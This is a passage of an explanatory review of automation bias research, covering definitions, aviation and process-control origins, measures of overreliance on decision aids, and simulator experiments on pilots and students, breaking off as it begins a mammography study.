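# Automation bias research, from describing the bias to testing countermeasures

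## What automation bias is and how research on it began

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system gave no warning, without enough checking. A system that gives a person warnings, diagnoses or recommendations is called a decision aid, whether or not it uses AI. Examples include cockpit warning systems, programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays, chatbots and car navigation units. Much of the early research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It began in aviation, decades before people used chatbots for advice.

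Researchers call acting on wrong automated advice a commission error. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar town turns left because the navigation unit says to, despite a no-entry sign at the corner. The unit's map is out of date because the street became one-way last year. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. The same driver would make this error if the unit normally chimed before no-entry streets and the driver, choosing the same turn without being told to, heard no chime and didn't stop at the sign.

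Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied the problem with NASA in the 1990s, gave the standard definition of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter. They defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that is usually good enough. A driver uses one when she follows a navigation system's spoken directions instead of reading street signs, and it usually works because the directions are usually right.

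The no-entry sign matters to both versions of the story. Without it, the driver would have made the same mistake, but nobody could fairly call it bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that contradicted the aid. They also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. That exclusion makes sense for their subject, which is assigning blame, but it is awkward for anyone trying to predict errors, since workload is one of the conditions that researchers most want to study.

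Commission errors include both the driver who never looks at a sign contradicting the navigation unit and the driver who sees the sign but decides that the unit must be right. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the work with Mosier, puts both under one definition. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, when a person never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, when the person knows of it and follows the aid anyway. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which mentions "discounting contradictory information", is a better fit for the driver who saw the sign than for the one who didn't look.

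Two explanations of the bias underlie the split. One is that people rely on the aid to save effort. The other is that they overtrust it, meaning they have more faith in it than its performance justifies. Skitka and Mosier favoured the first explanation, and Jovchevski and colleagues recount that a 2000 paper by Skitka's group found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions than people. In the group's earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance, but there the contradicting information was in plain view. Both explanations may well be right under different conditions. People skip looking for evidence when it takes work to find, but they need something like a high opinion of the machine to ignore evidence right in front of them.

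### Complacency, trust and the opposite error

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. A driver who stops watching the road because the car keeps its own lane is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency concerns where people direct their attention, while automation bias appears in the decisions they make. The two overlap considerably, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined them in a single attention-based model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

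Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from overreliance, which is the behavior of accepting output that the person should have rejected, because either can occur without the other. Trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but so does the wish to save time or effort. A driver who is late may follow a navigation unit that he thinks is mediocre. Students in one of Skitka's simulator experiments underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a count of errors when measuring overreliance.

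People also underuse automation. Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard terms for both errors in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a real example of each. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

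False alarms are the common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, that is, how often the dangerous condition occurs at all. Some invented numbers make the point. Say a warning device catches 99% of real faults and sounds falsely on 1% of healthy flights, and say that one flight in 10,000 has the fault. Over a million flights there will be 100 faults, of which the device catches 99. There will also be 999,900 healthy flights, and on about 9,999 of those the alarm sounds for nothing. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real:

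99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

A crew that learns to shrug at such an alarm is responding sensibly to experience, and will one day shrug at the real thing.

Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring automated advice that was right. Algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a narrower form in which people see an algorithm make a mistake and then avoid it, even when it does better than human judgement overall. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

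Besides use, misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley described the abuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people involved, whose job becomes whatever is left over. It can lead to both misuse and disuse. Of the four terms, abuse is the closest to what worried people in aviation and industry around 1980.

### Complacency in the cockpit

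*Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum by Wiener and Curry (1980), collected what was then known about pilots and automatic equipment, mostly accident reports and the impressions of people in the industry. A flight training manager had written that after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, good first officers displayed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train for command. The airline doubled their enroute training time.

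The best-known accident in the memorandum is the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. A landing-gear light failed to come on, and the crew tried to fix it while the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The autopilot disengaged without the crew noticing. The aircraft descended in a slow spiral and hit the ground, although an altitude alert had chimed and the crew's instruments were working.

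A second accident involved a small airliner, a Nord 262, leaving Los Angeles. It had a device that detects a loss of engine power on takeoff and automatically feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the air). The device is meant to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush. A broken hose triggered it on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was still running, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

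Neither case is a clean example of automation bias. An alert did sound in the accident near Miami, and the crew off Los Angeles made an error that went beyond anything the device had done. Wiener and Curry themselves warned against attributing such events to simple causes. A more basic problem is that an accident has no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the same crew would have done in a less automated cockpit.

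The memorandum's open questions have lasted better than its cases. Wiener and Curry asked whether a person who only monitors detects failures better or worse than a person at the controls, when operators bother to check whether an alarm is valid, and when they come to depend on a warning system as their main source of information, though its designers meant it as a backup. They also guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and get good at handling it, and very reliable equipment seldom needs them to step in, but equipment in between seems highly reliable and then fails.

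In a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety and called for experiments. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a paradoxical definition from the paper, in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, though they ought to prevent accidents. The term is still disputed, and SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference site, reports critics' complaint that the word replaces one big term with another and gives the false impression that the risk has been explained.

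### Bainbridge's ironies

The fullest early argument about why people fail as monitors came from process control, the running of industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task a machine can do and leaves the rest to people. In practice, the operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

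Operators who only monitor an automatic controller lose their fine judgement of when and how hard to act, so after years of monitoring, an expert who has to take over may handle the plant like a novice. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has not had this preparation, and must act when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

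Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

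Bainbridge's next point applies most directly to automated advice. The plant uses a computer because it makes these decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check the decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with, the operator has no good basis for deciding which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and the operator could not do it even with more effort or better character.

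Bainbridge proposes some modest remedies, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where hands-on control is unrealistic. Bainbridge also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. Where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge advises against planting artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. In a study by Ephrath, performance got worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their load. The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a person to step in.

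*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with no experiment, and its step from vigilance studies to control rooms is open to question. Wiener and Curry had pointed out that vigilance research dealt mainly with simple perception, such as detecting a light, while a pilot who checks the fuel has to remember figures and do arithmetic. In what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently. Bainbridge's word "impossible" was too strong for that case, at least over the length of an experiment.

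### Describing, diagnosing, intervening

Mosier and Skitka's experiments followed later in the 1990s and were largely descriptive. Descriptive studies measure how often people err when an aid is wrong or silent. Ideally, they also include a group that handles the same events without an aid, a comparison that accident reports lack.

A diagnostic model also includes claims about which conditions raise the error rate and why. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 synthesis is the main example, and explanatory work of this sort has grown since. Some of it is meant for practical use. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. A diagnostic model is useful when it makes predictions that could turn out false. If people show the bias because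 it saves effort, for instance, they should correct fewer errors when correcting takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants that found this pattern.

In an intervention trial, researchers deliberately change something, such as the training or the screen layout, and test whether errors fall. Before the present wave of AI, Skitka's programme was already testing a second crew member, extra training and a prompt to verify. Such trials multiplied around 2020, once many researchers were studying people who take advice from AI. Much of the newer work concerns explanations and cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they can see or accept the advice. All three kinds of work can be part of one literature. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2012 review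 by Goddard and colleagues used nearly the same division, covering the frequency of automation bias, its mediators and its mitigators.

Keeping the three separate matters because a high error rate does not by itself show which countermeasure would work, and a plausible diagnosis can suggest one that fails. For example, complacency among operators suggests a need for training, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the evidence up to 2010 that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. According to the summary of trials in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations meant to help people catch bad recommendations can increase overreliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

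Researchers testing a countermeasure also have to count both the errors people make by following wrong advice and the errors they make by ignoring correct advice. A warning that frightened drivers into ignoring their navigation units would prevent the wrong turn into the one-way street, but it would also leave many of them lost when the unit was right.

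## How overreliance is measured

Researchers measure overreliance in several ways, and the same behavior can give a rate of 7% under one and 65% under another. An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A radiographer looks at 100 X-rays and decides whether each one shows a fracture. After each decision she sees an aid's answer and can change her own. Her first answers are right in 70 cases and the aid's in 80, and they overlap like this:

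| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Radiographer wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

Each case has only two possible answers, so the radiographer and the aid disagree in the 38 cases where exactly one of them is right. In the other 62 they agree, and she keeps her answer. She switches to the aid's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the aid is right, and in 7 of the 14 where only she is right. Her final accuracy is 81%, made up of the 56 cases both got right, the 18 helpful switches, and the 7 correct answers she kept. That is one point higher than the aid alone, and 13 points below the 94% she would have scored by choosing the right answer whenever they disagreed.

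### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The simplest measure is agreement, the percentage of final answers that match the aid's. The radiographer's is 87%, but she had already given 62 of those 87 answers before she saw the advice. Agreement with wrong advice is a closer measure of overreliance. The aid is wrong in 20 cases, and her final answer matches it in 13 of them, or 65%, but she had already made six of those 13 errors before she saw the advice.

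Doctors can often make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestions. In a randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who could see an AI's suggestions gave a first diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors in another group, whose AI suggestions were generated but never shown to them, made the matching error in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference between the groups is a better guide to the AI's influence than the 57%, and it was not statistically significant.

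Switch fraction deals with the overlap by using the person's first answer. It is usually the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer, which for the radiographer is 25/38, or 66%. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as the percentage of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which makes hers 25%. Neither definition distinguishes helpful switches from harmful ones. Someone who made 24 helpful switches and one harmful one would have the same switch fraction as the radiographer and a final accuracy of 93%.

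Final accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how people used the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a hypothetical case in which an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow half of its advice at random, so their accuracy is 50%. One kind of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90% and override the remaining 10%, even though all the advice they override is correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would judge the two explanations equally good.

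Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments selected for having an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported agreement and eight reported switch fraction. Twenty used a two-step design in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. Researchers need the first answer to identify a switch, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on it, and that in many real jobs the advice is on the screen from the start. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how much people rely on an aid at work.

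### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the aid estimates 40%, and the pathologist then revises the estimate to 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

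Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe the formula's problems in *Stuck on Suggestions*. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 39, advice of 40 and a final estimate of 42 give a weight of 3. People who move away from the advice get negative values, and people who overshoot it get values above 1. Researchers often clip these values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect.

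Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. It does not show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the advice is 40, a pathologist who drops from 20 to 10 scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, and one who rises from 20 to 25 gets the same score, 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. Two weeks passed between the unaided and aided estimates in their experiment, so the measure would count ordinary inconsistency in judging the same image twice as some reliance on the aid.

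A high weight also does not necessarily indicate overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible for well-meant, independent advice, while people on average move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Whether 0.5 is overreliance depends on how good the aid is compared with the person, which the formula does not take into account.

### The two-part measure

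In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring good and bad reliance separately. Both measures use only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice.

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

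The radiographer's relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 7/14, or 50%. A perfect score on each is 100%. She usually accepts correct advice when her first answer is wrong, but she gives up a correct answer half the time when the advice is wrong.

The 62 cases of agreement are left out because nobody can tell whether a person who already held the aid's view relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason. The older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts the six shared errors as overreliance. Leaving them out is fairer to the radiographer, but the measure then misses any harm the aid does by confirming a mistake she might otherwise have caught on a second look.

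Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave advice without explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance only 30%, so the participants' main error was ignoring good advice. Measuring only overreliance would have missed this. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a borderline significant increase, and relative self-reliance hardly changed.

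A single score that combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice can hide changes in either one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

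The measure needs many cases. Each participant in the hotel experiment saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight. If people got about half of those eight right at first, as they did overall, each had around four chances to show self-reliance, and one decision could move a person's score by 25 points. Individual scores are therefore unreliable, though averages over 100 people are much steadier.

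Schemmer and colleagues also set a standard, calling reliance appropriate if the person with the aid does better than either would alone. The radiographer meets it, with 81% against the aid's 80%, even though she gave up half of the correct answers that the aid contradicted. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether to keep the aid, but poor for deciding whether she shows automation bias.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

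*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the literature. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little. But when researchers sort the individual decisions in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. The framework resolves this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

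Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree. The radiographer's is 66% (25 of 38 disagreements). The researchers compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, which sees the case and both answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the X-rays contain enough information for the ideal decision-maker to choose correctly every time, it would side with the aid in 24 of the disagreements (63%) and score 94%. By this standard, the radiographer over-relies on the aid by only one case.

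To put a price on that one case, imagine that the ideal decision-maker had to follow the aid 25 times, as she did. It would accept the 24 good recommendations and one bad one, and score 93%. The best that anyone could do without looking at the individual cases is 80%, by always following the aid. The gap between 80% and 94% is 14 points, and her losses as shares of it are:

reliance loss = (94 − 93) / 14 ≈ 7%

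discrimination loss = (93 − 81) / 14 ≈ 86%

The remaining 7% is the single point by which she beat the aid. Almost all of her trouble is in telling good advice from bad, so a general warning to trust the aid less would address the wrong problem.

The result depends heavily on what she could have known. If nothing in the X-rays distinguished good advice from bad, she would do best to follow the aid in all 38 disagreements, because it is right in 24 of them. Her 66% would then be underreliance. Researchers rarely know how much information a case contains, since every X-ray or question is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats every outcome as foreseeable, which counts some bad luck as poor discrimination. They then checked their conclusions with a version that groups similar cases.

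They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's group had suspected overreliance, and the reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Whatever the participants did, that experiment had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

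### The same errors over different denominators

The radiographer's seven harmful switches can appear in a paper as any of these rates:

| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 7% |
| The 25 switches she made | 28% |
| The 20 cases where the aid was wrong | 35% |
| The 14 cases where she was right and the aid wrong | 50% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients the aid will harm needs the 7% figure. Someone studying how well people resist wrong advice needs the 50% figure, because a harmful switch was impossible in the other 86 cases. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% among pathologists, based on 38 harmful switches in 560 evaluations. Those 38 make up 57% of the 67 switches the pathologists made.

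Rates over all cases also fall when the aid improves, even if people are just as easy to mislead. If the radiographer's aid were wrong in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 20, she would initially be right in about seven of those ten. If she still switched to the wrong answer half the time, her harmful switches would drop from 7% of all cases to 3.5%. For the same reason, the rates rise in experiments where researchers include extra cases with wrong advice to have enough to study.

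Some papers report only the net change in accuracy, not the number of switches. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. As net changes, the radiographer's figures would be a rise of 22.5 points and a fall of 35. A net change can't be converted back into a rate of harmful switches, because switches from wrong answers to right ones cancel out some of the switches from right to wrong. To compare two studies, a reader needs the counts behind the percentages, including how often the aid was wrong and how often people were right without it.

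### Errors and checking

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, include a lack of verification in their definition of a commission error. An error count can show that someone followed a wrong suggestion, but not that they failed to verify it. A radiographer who gives up a correct answer may not have looked at the X-ray again, or she may have studied it closely and persuaded herself that a shadow was a fracture. Both cases look the same in the data, but a prompt to check would help only in the first.

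For this reason, some studies also record information sampling, meaning which evidence people consult before they decide. In electronic prescribing, researchers can log whether a doctor opens the drug references. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research in which people who viewed more of this information made fewer commission errors. It also describes "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, in which people opened enough information to tell that the aid was wrong but followed it anyway. When all the evidence is on one screen, there are no clicks to log, so researchers can track eye movements to check whether a person looked at the relevant instrument or part of the image.

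These records are better evidence that someone didn't check than that they did, because a doctor who opened the reference may not have taken it in. Skipping a check isn't always a fault, since checking everything a reliable aid produces would take up most of the time it saves. To say that someone checked too little, researchers need to compare that person's checking with an optimal strategy.

Self-reported reliance, like self-reported trust, is only a rough guide to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The experiment recorded use of the AI's explanations separately from use of the underlying evidence. People who reported more reliance tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

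### Conversations with language models

The measures so far all need a moment when a person has an answer, receives advice and makes a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models rarely have one. A tenant might use a chatbot to write a complaint to her landlord. She asks about the rules, likes one of the arguments it offers, drafts a letter, pastes it in for comments and rewrites it twice. She has no first answer to switch from, and the chatbot's early replies influence her later questions. The chatbot may also be partly right, giving a sound argument but the wrong legal deadline. If she uses the argument and looks up the deadline herself, neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes what she did.

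Many uses, such as advice about a relationship or a career, also have no agreed right answer. The few reliance studies on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues found mostly avoided these problems by asking people to judge whether factual statements were true or false. This makes the old measures usable but leaves out most of what people do with chatbots.

One proposed replacement is edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another. Researchers would compare the user's drafts with the final version, and also measure how similar the sentences and paragraphs are in meaning. These measures show how much of the model's output people adopt, which is closer to agreement than to overreliance. The tenant could reword every sentence of a letter but keep the wrong deadline, or could check every line and find no reason to change anything.

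They also suggest tracking adoption turn by turn over a whole session to see whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. That would suit the tenant's case better than a single before-and-after comparison. But her later questions depend on the earlier replies, so it would still be hard to know what she would have written alone. A comparison group without the chatbot, as in the simulation with doctors, could show what people write alone on average.

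Of the measures listed, planting errors tests overreliance most directly. Researchers put known mistakes into a model's output and record how many of them people miss, along with signs of checking such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions. Because the researchers know how many errors there were to catch, they can calculate the share that people missed. However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

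For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues want to judge reliance by its outcome, such as whether users reached their goal or how they felt afterwards. This could be measured days or weeks later if necessary. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the desired result. This definition works where there is no answer key, but outcomes depend on luck as well as the user's judgement. A tenant who used the model to write an excellent letter would count as overreliant if a stubborn landlord rejected it. If the letter gave the wrong deadline and the landlord didn't notice, the tenant would not count as overreliant.

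Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures without testing them. None of the measures directly tracks whether people lose the ability to do the task alone. To measure that, Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest periodic tests with the AI switched off, which they have tried only in simulation.

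## Simulator and laboratory experiments that established the bias

In the experiments that established complacency and automation bias, researchers made an automated system fail at moments they chose and counted how many people noticed. Some of the best-known percentages come from very small groups, and nearly all come from systems that failed far more often than an airline or hospital would tolerate.

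### Missed failures in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people each fly four 30-minute sessions of a simple simulation on a personal computer. They had to do a manual tracking task, manage the fuel, and catch the malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automated routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

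People with the constant routine caught 33% of its failures, while people with the variable one caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Both groups had the same three jobs, so workload alone can't explain it. High reliability doesn't seem to explain it either, since the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. People seem to keep checking a system only if its behavior changes.

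Workload still mattered. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable, which means the failures were easy enough to see for anyone who was looking.

The routine failed repeatedly within each session, whereas real equipment can run for months without trouble. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. People busy with several tasks often missed the failure, especially late in the session. This design is closer to real work, where the failure that matters is often a first failure, meaning the first error after a run of correct performance. But each session yields only one hit or miss, so researchers need many more people to get a reliable detection rate.

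### Pilots and engine fires

An early demonstration of automation bias involved checklists. NASA researchers had built two electronic checklists for a flight simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it, and the other detected completed items and marked them off automatically. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared both with a paper checklist during a simulated engine emergency. Seventy-five percent of the crews with the self-marking version shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of the crews with the paper checklist.

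Those percentages rest on very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe what appears to be the same simulation, with twelve airline crews and three kinds of checklist. An even split would put four crews in each group, so the famous result would be three crews making the mistake in one group and one in another. If four of the eight crews in those two groups would have made the mistake with either checklist, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about one time in four.

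The researchers suggested that crews gathered less information because they were reading the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems. They thought that carrying out the steps from memory discouraged information gathering in a similar way. If they are right, part of the problem predates electronic aids and would arise with any procedure that people can carry out without checking the actual state of the system.

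*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported a study of airline pilots who regularly flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. The pilots made omission errors on 55% of the occasions when the automation failed and nothing alerted them. When the warning system gave a false engine fire alert, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

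According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides the warning message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their stated rule contradicts the most natural defence of their behavior, that a pilot should treat any fire warning as real because a fire is so much worse than a needless shutdown.

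Afterwards, 67% of the pilots recalled seeing at least one other sign of fire, though the simulator had shown none. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it recurred in a 2001 study of crews. Mosier attributes it to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. Questions asked after the flight can't show whether the pilots misread their instruments during the emergency or filled in the evidence later to make sense of what they had done.

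The experiment varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. It had no group flying without the aids, which seriously limits what the 55% miss rate can show, since nobody knows how many of the same events pilots would have missed with ordinary instruments. The lack of a comparison group hardly matters for the false fire warning, because pilots don't normally shut down healthy engines for no reason.

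### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the missing comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in the report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

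Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The events, displays and other tasks were the same for both groups, so this is good evidence that having an aid causes omission errors. (The unaided group's 97% is a measure of noticing, since even a press of the wrong button counted as a detection.)

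The students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors on the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one of them made none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The unaided group has no comparable figure because it had no directives to follow.

Students with the aid still did better overall. The averages break down like this:

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
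| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the reported totals, which add up only if the unaided group gets full marks for the events with wrong directives. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. On these averages, it would have had to fail on roughly 20% of events, instead of 12%, before the students were better off without it. That assumes their habits would stay the same and that all errors are equally bad, but in a real cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine is worse than missing eleven radio calls.

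It isn't clear what the students did with the effort they saved. Those with the aid did no better at the joystick task and rated the work no easier. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so after the session, when they may have been trying to explain their own behavior.

The design has other limits. The aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes of flying, or once every five and a half minutes. If failures were rarer, people would make fewer errors per hour, but they might be more likely to err at each failure because they would have less reason to expect one. The participants were also students earning course credit, who faced no real consequences for missing a gauge. Still, *Automation Bias* had already reported high error rates among professional pilots, and the review of experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of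 automation* concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in both novices and experts.

The exact rates are less dependable than the direction of the effect. A follow-up with 144 students used the same simulation and the same numbers of failures, but also tested training, prompts and a second crew member. Error rates averaged 31% for omissions and 54% for commissions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a wider spread in earlier studies from Manzey's group. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly. A figure such as 65% therefore describes one group of people with one aid and one set of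 instructions, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a different setting.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

The first strong medical evidence came from breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a human film reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) investigated how often readers make mistakes when the software does. A large UK trial of one such tool had included too few cancers that the tool missed to answer this question, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and the tool had missed 20 of these, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places.

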